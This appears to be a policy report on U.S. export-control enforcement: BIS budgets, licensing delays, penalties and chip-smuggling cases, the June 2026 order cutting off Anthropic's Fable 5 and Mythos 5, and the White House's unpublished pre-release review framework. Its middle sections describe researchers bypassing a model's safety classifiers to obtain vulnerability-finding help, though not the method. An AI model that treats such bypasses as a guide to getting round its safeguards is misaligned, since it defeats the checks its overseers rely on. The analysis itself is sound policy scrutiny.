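| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 247 | 299 | 669 |

Torres puts enforcement funding in the 2027 request at about $255 million, $46 million less than Kessler's figure. They may be counting overheads differently. The request would raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

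BIS asked Congress for an extra $112 million for fiscal 2026 and received $44 million. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The Senate committee's bill would give BIS $414.2 million, most of what it wants, according to a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The government is running on a stopgap budget, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend to 19 March 2027. Stopgaps usually hold agencies near the previous year's spending, so BIS could be almost halfway through the fiscal year before it can hire on the scale it has planned.

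The case for more staff is strong. BIS told Congress that each of its enforcement agents handles an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. With about 250 working days a year, an agent has between five and six days for each case or lead, barely enough to trace one shipment through two shell companies in different countries. Kessler thinks the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double it.

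BIS may not know which kinds of staff it needs. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last studied its staffing as a whole in 2016. It works out its needs each year while preparing its budget request. This isn't adequate for an agency that wants 370 more enforcement posts in a single year and has to decide how many should be investigators, chip engineers or Mandarin speakers, though it may be for one that adds a few posts at a time. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to write a plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO it didn't intend to respond any further.

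### Slower licences, larger penalties

BIS processed 30,500 licence applications in 2025, about 20% fewer than its yearly average for 2019 to 2023, according to the Senate Banking Committee letter, which cites the bureau's annual reports. The average application took 62 days, up from 38 in 2023, but the 62-day figure is weaker evidence because Warren took it from a Politico article.

If these figures are right, the queue has grown even though BIS is finishing less work. The number of applications pending at any moment is roughly the number processed per day multiplied by the days each one takes:

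- 2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 = about 5,200
- At the 2019–2023 average volume and the 2023 speed: 38,125 ÷ 365 × 38 = about 4,000

Licensing is also expensive. The unit that handles it had 218 posts and $74 million in fiscal 2024, or about $2,400 for every application processed in 2025. That is roughly twice what RSICC charges for a request that needs its extended reviews. The BIS figure overstates the cost of licensing, because the unit also writes export rules, checks compliance with arms treaties and investigates whether imports threaten national security. Kessler said that BIS had started more than a dozen of these import investigations, which the President uses to impose tariffs. The unit has to divide its time between them and licensing.

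Warren blames the delays partly on lost staff, but her figure of about 20% covers the whole Commerce Department. She asked how many people had left BIS itself. Miller & Chevalier also cite significant turnover and a long government shutdown as reasons for slower licensing. But they report that BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers when its 2026 budget rose.

Two weeks before Warren's letter, Kessler told Congress that BIS under the previous administration had been rubber-stamping licences, even for sensitive technologies and companies on the Entity List, and that exporters treated penalties as a cost of doing business. If so, a longer review may simply be a more careful one. To support that, BIS would need to show that it now refuses more of the dangerous sales, but Kessler gave no figures for refusals.

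His figures for penalties are impressive. BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 its administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025. The three settlements Kessler singled out came to $383 million:

- Applied Materials, $252 million, over chipmaking equipment
- Cadence, $95 million as its administrative penalty, over design software
- Bosch, about $36 million, over sensors and automotive software

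None of the three cases involved smuggled AI chips. The companies are all large and established, can pay a fine, and want to keep doing business with Americans. Bosch reported itself. The penalty totals are good evidence that BIS has become tougher on such companies, but they are little evidence of its success against a trader who sets up a company in order to smuggle.

### The smuggling cases

In mid-November 2026, officials from the Departments of Justice and Commerce issued a joint statement on their work against chip smuggling (Department of Justice, 2026). They said that six investigations under the Trump administration had led to charges against 17 defendants over chips worth billions of dollars, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調査* (黃, 2026).

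The largest known case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a US manufacturer. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia technology to China. On 8 December they added a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that part of the scheme served Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) describes Shao as the owner of a company that makes components for Chinese missiles and radar. No court has yet tested these allegations.

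The case, which Viviani puts at $2.5 billion, gives some idea of the scale of smuggling. Assuming each chip and its share of the server cost between $30,000 and $50,000, that sum would buy 50,000 to 83,000 chips. This range covers only one case, so it leaves out every scheme that investigators haven't found, and it would be too high even for this case if some of the servers stayed where the paperwork said they would. Estimating all smuggling would require comparing the chips Nvidia has sold with those that inspectors or data centre records can account for, or counting the advanced chips in use in China and subtracting the legal imports. Both methods depend on records that companies have reason to keep private.

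Megaspeed's case shows how long BIS can take to act on a suspicion. According to the joint statement, BIS opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it demanded Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "do not sell" list, and BIS officers visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after the visit. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and says it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

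The events after the visit are disputed. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission for the contact. The staff declined to meet. Kessler told them within hours of receiving the forwarded emails to handle the case "strictly by the book", and BIS later paused its work at the Justice Department's request, according to the timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, places the pause after the lawyer's contact, but that order doesn't prove that one caused the other, since agencies often step back when prosecutors take over.

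The delay in listing Megaspeed is harder to explain. Investigators sometimes hold off on listing a suspect to avoid alerting it, but the police had already visited Megaspeed. Nvidia had also stopped selling to it based on much the same information.

Relations with Singapore also seem to have suffered. Its government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report that Public Trust Tracker cites. BIS needs the goodwill of foreign governments because its officers rely on local police to enter premises.

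### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters someone who weighs only money if the expected cost of breaking the rules exceeds the gain:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability of being caught and punished, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the illegal sale. A $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of punishment has an expected cost of $1 million, so it deters sales that would gain the seller less than that.

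Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put one of its customers on the Entity List, and kept supplying equipment from there without a licence. Miller & Chevalier report that the penalty of about $252 million was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. The sales were therefore worth about $126 million. The company's gain is not public, so the table uses several assumed values for it.

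| Assumed gain as a share of sales | Gain | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $19 million | 7.5% |
| 30% | $38 million | 15% |
| 50% | $63 million | 25% |
| 100% | $126 million | 50% |

At a 30% profit, BIS would need to catch and fully punish more than 15% of such sales. The last row is for a company that expects that losing the customer would also mean losing later business. The size of the sale makes no difference, because the maximum penalty rises in proportion. The table assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum. If companies expect half the maximum, every probability in the right-hand column doubles.

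The calculation also assumes that the company knowingly risked a penalty, but BIS described the violation as closer to a mistake. The company's compliance staff judged the Korean equipment by a test that customs lawyers use for imports but that is not in the export regulations. A large fine can still help in such cases by persuading companies to hire people who know the rules. BIS found that Bosch's small export compliance team had lacked the expertise and resources to deal with a new rule in 2020.

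Fines do much less to deter a smuggler with few assets. Suppose a shell company sells $10 million of servers to a barred buyer, makes a $4 million profit and moves $3 million of it elsewhere. BIS could fine the company up to $20 million but collect only the $1 million left in its accounts, so the owners would come out $3 million ahead even if they were certain to be caught. Prison is then the main deterrent, and it works only on people US authorities can arrest.

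Nobody outside the government can say whether the chance of punishment for chip smuggling is above 15%, because the total amount of smuggling is unknown. The New York case offers a rough test. If prosecutors prove the whole $2.5 billion and catch no other scheme, they will have punished at least 15% of smuggling by value if the total is about $17 billion or less. More agents and more time to bring cases would raise the chance of punishment. Torres reports that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, has asked Congress to extend the period for bringing cases from five years to ten.

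### Failures that money would not fix

An agent with 45 cases and leads is short of time, and a bigger budget would help. Other failures have continued for reasons that have little to do with money, and they are easier to recognise if we ask how much BIS would have had to spend to act differently.

Officials from the reviewing agencies told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions without consulting them, even though all the agencies had agreed on those conditions. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. This may be true of many of them, and GAO's summary doesn't include how often this happened or whether any chips were diverted as a result. But if the conditions were redundant, the other departments could have confirmed it in a short email. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to consult them, which remains open.

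Adding a company to the Entity List also takes little work once someone has done the research. The Senate Banking Committee letter cites a Reuters report that the government held off listing more than 100 firms that officials had judged to be security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Warren also quotes a claim that the Trump administration blocked BIS from adding them. If that is right, the firms went unlisted because officials above the bureau chose not to act. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is better-documented evidence of the same problem, since BIS had already written and published the rule when the government suspended it during trade talks.

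An elected government may reasonably decide that a trade agreement is worth more than a tighter blacklist, but suspending rules makes enforcement harder. An exporter that has seen BIS publish a rule, suspend it and extend the suspension has little reason to spend money on finding out who owns its customers.

Policy towards the Gulf has changed even more. In July 2026 BIS issued a rule that gives the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. Warren says it allows G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy advanced chips without a licence, despite reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. She also notes that Emirati officials and companies had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. This is an accusation of capture, meaning that a regime serves private interests instead of its stated purpose, but the timing alone doesn't prove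 it. The administration had announced a year earlier that it wanted to export American AI technology to friendly countries, and the rule fits that policy. Whatever the motive, if G42 no longer needs a licence, hiring more agents would not stop chips from leaking through it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not write all of its own rules. Its announcement of the November controls on rented chips, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The new rule is stricter than what came before, so pressure from above can tighten controls as well as loosen them. But the BIS staff enforcing the rule must now decide what counts as "significant" computing power in a text that other people drafted.

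The licensing delays probably have both kinds of cause. A smaller or less experienced staff would take longer over each application. Warren also cites reports that Kessler has been holding up applications by personally reviewing large amounts of paperwork. If so, the 38 licensing and technical posts in the 2027 request would get applications to Kessler sooner, but the applications would still have to wait for Kessler's review.

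## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the licensing powers it uses for chips to two of Anthropic's AI models, which customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it cut off access for everyone.

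Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cyber security programme.

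The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, describes running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

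| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions approved by the government |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, while talks continued about other partners |

The figure of more than 100 institutions comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

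### Sorting users by nationality

A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

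US export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. To obey the letter precisely, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship, residence status and current location. A passport check alone would have wrongly blocked a French engineer with a green card from using Fable 5 in Ohio, and wrongly allowed an American to use it while visiting Paris, which the letter's wording prohibited. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify even nationality in real time.

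Business customers made this harder. Many companies connect a model to their own software, and their employees use it without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that a foreign employee or contractor might reach the models this way, through a coding tool or an automated workflow. Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to know who was using the models.

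The nuclear software centre RSICC can apply nationality rules because it asks for every citizenship before it sends anything, and it sends about 5,000 packages a year. At that rate it would need almost 20,000 years to process 100 million people. An automated passport scan would be far quicker, but even a good one makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose Fable 5 had 100 million users, the letter barred 60 million of them, and the check got 1% of each group wrong. (These figures are invented, though Anthropic did speak of "hundreds of millions" of people.)

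- Wrongful admissions: 0.01 × 60 million = 600,000
- Wrongful exclusions: 0.01 × 40 million = 400,000

The letter set no acceptable error rate, so any of the 600,000 wrongful admissions could have exposed Anthropic to a penalty, while the wrongful exclusions would have lost it only revenue and goodwill. Faced with such unequal risks, a company that cannot yet identify its users will probably respond to an order to exclude some people by shutting out everyone.

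A few weeks' notice might have avoided this. Anthropic could have started with business customers, which already hold immigration records for their staff. But officials thought there was an open security hole, and giving notice would have meant leaving it open while Anthropic built the checks.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. The order named no country, but because it barred foreign nationals, Europeans would have lost access even if Anthropic had sorted its users perfectly by nationality. Americans also lost access, though the order was not aimed at them.

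When Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, he attached a list of approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department evidently now trusted approved employers enough to give their foreign staff access. Checking affiliation instead of nationality is practical for about 100 organisations because each knows who works for it. The change also let these foreign employees use the less protected of the two models while the American public still couldn't use the safer one.

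### A doctrine for laboratories

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the department's export control bureau, BIS, privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect without public consultation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

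Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. It is hard to see how the second ground justifies barring people with no link to those intelligence services.

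The government relied on the deemed export doctrine to reach foreigners inside the United States. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This rule makes sense in a laboratory, because a visiting researcher who studies the drawings for a jet engine can take the knowledge home without shipping anything. The manager also knows who the visitors are and can lock the drawings away.

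Someone using a hosted model never sees its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such use is a "release" at all. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not reveal it. The deemed export rule also covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which only a machine runs. Using a hosted model resembles running object code, except that the user doesn't even get a copy.

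BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software. It issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes the opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests the House thought BIS lacked this authority, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

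The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means training a new model on a hosted model's answers. If distillation transfers the technology, access starts to look like release. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat object code as a release. This is a good argument about the text of the rules but a weaker one about the danger, because Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities through distillation.

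Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. The first applies export controls to the models' weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Under the second theory, particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for a cyber attack. This comes closest to what worried officials, but it justifies blocking only those answers. A ban on all use makes sense under this theory only if the safeguards can't separate them from harmless answers, such as a menu translation.

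The law on this remains unsettled. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court much less to decide. BIS's rule on rented chips avoids much of the problem because it applies to shipping a physical chip, which is clearly an export.

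### How serious the weakness was

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. That company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards so that it would identify flaws in software.

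Officials described this as grave. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", Rozenshtein reports. Administration officials went further, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They reasoned that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop reported. A separate worry, about a Mythos partner with links to China, rests on anonymous sources.

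Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a safety margin. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Many security specialists agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that more than 120 professionals signed (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (SC Media), and argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Stamos later said he had reviewed an analysis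 of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

Not all of these critics were disinterested. Several run or work for security companies, which have a use for such models, and one of the best known, Katie Moussouris, got her copy of the research from Anthropic. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison with other models, so Anthropic would have risked being caught if it had invented the result. If the result is right, a barred foreigner could have immediately done the same work with another model. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities.

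The comparison covers only the flaws in one report, though, and a method that gets past the safeguards for a harmless task might, with more work, get past them for a dangerous one. Anthropic rates the model behind those safeguards above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. An official with a few hours to decide couldn't be sure the bypass would stay minor.

Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out both sides in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The case for acting first is that the government should stop the possible export before settling the technical merits. This is reasonable when stopping does little harm and the review is quick, but here every customer lost the model and the review took more than two weeks. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the department's export controls, argues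 that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, that loose ones let technology leak to rivals, and that no technical fix is permanent.

### No written findings, no appeal

The two sides disagree about what they said to each other that Friday. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had brushed off the government's concerns. The official familiar with the outreach said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat, and said officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. All of these people spoke anonymously, so outsiders have little reason to believe one side over the other.

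Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. A short written finding would have helped by setting out what Amazon's researchers did, which abilities they reached and what Anthropic had to fix.

The government had people who could have written an assessment. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, officials may not have asked it before sending the letter, or they may have decided that even very strong safeguards weren't enough, and it is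 impossible to tell which without the assessment.

Kessler also said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need sign-off from the other departments that review ordinary licence applications, so a single shipment of chips can get more formal scrutiny than this order did. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable" tool the administration had, and criticised the administration for bypassing its own voluntary scheme for reviewing new models.

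On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations, and asked who would decide whether to lift the order and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. Anthropic needed those answers too, because without them it could hardly know when it had done enough to have the order lifted.

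The letter explained how to apply for a licence. But according to the figure Elizabeth Warren cited, the average application took 62 days in 2025, more than three times as long as the controls lasted. Anthropic negotiated instead. Its technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June, and talks continued daily. A company worth almost a trillion dollars can get that kind of attention, but a start-up that received the same letter probably couldn't. Anthropic's customers were not included in the talks, and Legion could only sue.

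Anthropic has since proposed making such decisions less improvised by scoring the severity of a bypass, and is drafting the score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attack then needs and how easily others could discover the method. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first factor if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could act when a score passed a set threshold, but it would need its own testers, since the companies would otherwise be scoring bypasses of their own models.

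### The conditions for lifting the controls

Lutnick ended the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, as Sobhan reports from a letter seen by Reuters. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. In its redeployment statement, Anthropic also promised to:

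- give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about significant bypasses;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Some of the burden of exclusion therefore moved from foreigners to programmers of any nationality whose work resembles hacking. Filtering requests suits a hosted tool much better than the original order did, because Anthropic can inspect a request without knowing who sent it.

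None of these published conditions required Anthropic to record its users' nationality. Unless the company has since started doing so, another such order would probably force it to switch the models off for everyone again. To prepare for one, Anthropic would have to collect proof of citizenship and residence from a vast number of people, nearly all of them harmless, and keep those records secure.

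## The White House trusted partner list

Ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an order that set out a less restrictive arrangement. Developers would volunteer their strongest models for government testing, and the government would help choose the "trusted partners", the organisations that could use the models before the public. By late summer officials were regularly approving partners for new models, under rules they had shown to a few companies but refused to publish.

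### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The order grew out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a new model that the company restricted in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting every new model, though some officials wanted first access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Under a draft order, the government would ask developers for access up to 90 days before wider release. Trump abruptly decided not to sign that draft, which then leaked to Gizmodo (*Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*).

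The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days. The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The NSA employs people who can judge hacking ability. But the test measures nothing else, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help design a pathogen.

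Under the order, the developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, which comes later. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If they have it for three weeks, the public could wait 51 days from the start of the review.

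During this process the developer and the government "collaborate" to select the partners, aiming to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. Another clause calls for the government's civilian cyber agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these institutions are likely to be among an AI company's biggest customers, so a list that starts from those customers could easily miss them.

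The clause on licensing provides only that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority to block a release, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic on 12 June.

### Partners before rules

OpenAI was the next company to limit a release, restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June after the administration asked it to stagger the launch. The Miami Herald reports that OpenAI agreed to approve access one customer at a time. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, access went to a handful of US organisations that the White House had approved. The government issued no public order, and the framework meant to govern such choices was still five weeks from completion.

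It is hard to say how voluntary this was. The government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, which might persuade any company to accept a request it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI may also have thought the caution was justified, since it already ran a partner programme for its cyber security model. Seeing what happens to a developer that refuses would be a better test, but no such case has become public.

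On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had told the Treasury to set up. Its job is to coordinate the companies and agencies that scan software with AI, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which patches are most urgent. The order gives it no role in choosing who may use a model. But on 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One source said that Gold Eagle would become the central body deciding which partners could use new models, which Quartz (2026) also reports.

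The White House denied that it approves releases, and an official called the companies' participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web. But CNBC's report was about approving partners, which the government could do without approving releases.

Government records released later in a lawsuit support CNBC's main point. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises an index in which the government listed 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, and described them as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access". The government also said that the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy within the White House.

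It seems that a developer proposes customers and ONCD clears them. The index doesn't show whether ONCD ever rejects a customer. An office that approved every list would send much the same emails as one that vetted each customer carefully. The index also doesn't confirm that Gold Eagle has any role in the process.

On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is as good at hacking as those two models, but a company left off the American lists now had a possible substitute.

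### The seven-page framework

The finished framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, a day before the order's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the final text at the White House to a group that also included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*; Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios reports that attendees could not scan or photograph it, so even the companies that attended are working largely from memory.

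What the public knows of its contents comes mainly from unnamed people at those briefings. They told Axios that:

- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly;
- during the 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access;
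- officials from several parts of the administration share the review;
- nothing in the framework restricts open models once their developers have released them.

Secure storage and logs are sensible because a new model is especially valuable to a thief before release. If it leaked, investigators could start with the logs of who had used it. Limiting employees' access also partly addresses the neglected problem of companies using powerful models internally before anyone outside has tested them. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, when staff might already have been using them for months.

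The loose definitions may matter less than they seem to, because the NSA's classified threshold could make them precise and a developer can ask whether its model is covered. One person briefed on the framework told Axios that the test amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for a company whose staff talk to the White House every week, but a smaller developer may not know whom to ask. The same report says companies still had unanswered questions in September, including how to engage the government.

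Reporters described the exemption for open models before they had much detail, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) emphasised the models' lower price. Exempting open-weight models makes sense after release, because nobody can recall them, but for the same reason they would benefit most from a review before release.

Nolan found companies divided over whether the exemption helps them. Developers trying to catch up with the leaders face fewer obstacles, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others don't know whether they could submit an open model. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though their developers probably wouldn't have volunteered them to the NSA.

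### Attempts to see it

In a letter on 3 August, five senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict models, which officials would decide, and how an affected company could submit evidence or appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They gave it 30 days to reply. The White House briefing on 4 August was for companies only.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which customers get a powerful technology.

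In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They conceded that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

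The government sent 132 pages of records in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes this as a very partial disclosure. On 30 October the government withheld in full the 30 most important records, which ran to 60 pages and included the framework, the 28 messages about partners and a draft of the executive order from 24 May. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. On 6 November, Bot Mutiny reported on the government's reasons for the refusal and found no court ruling on them.

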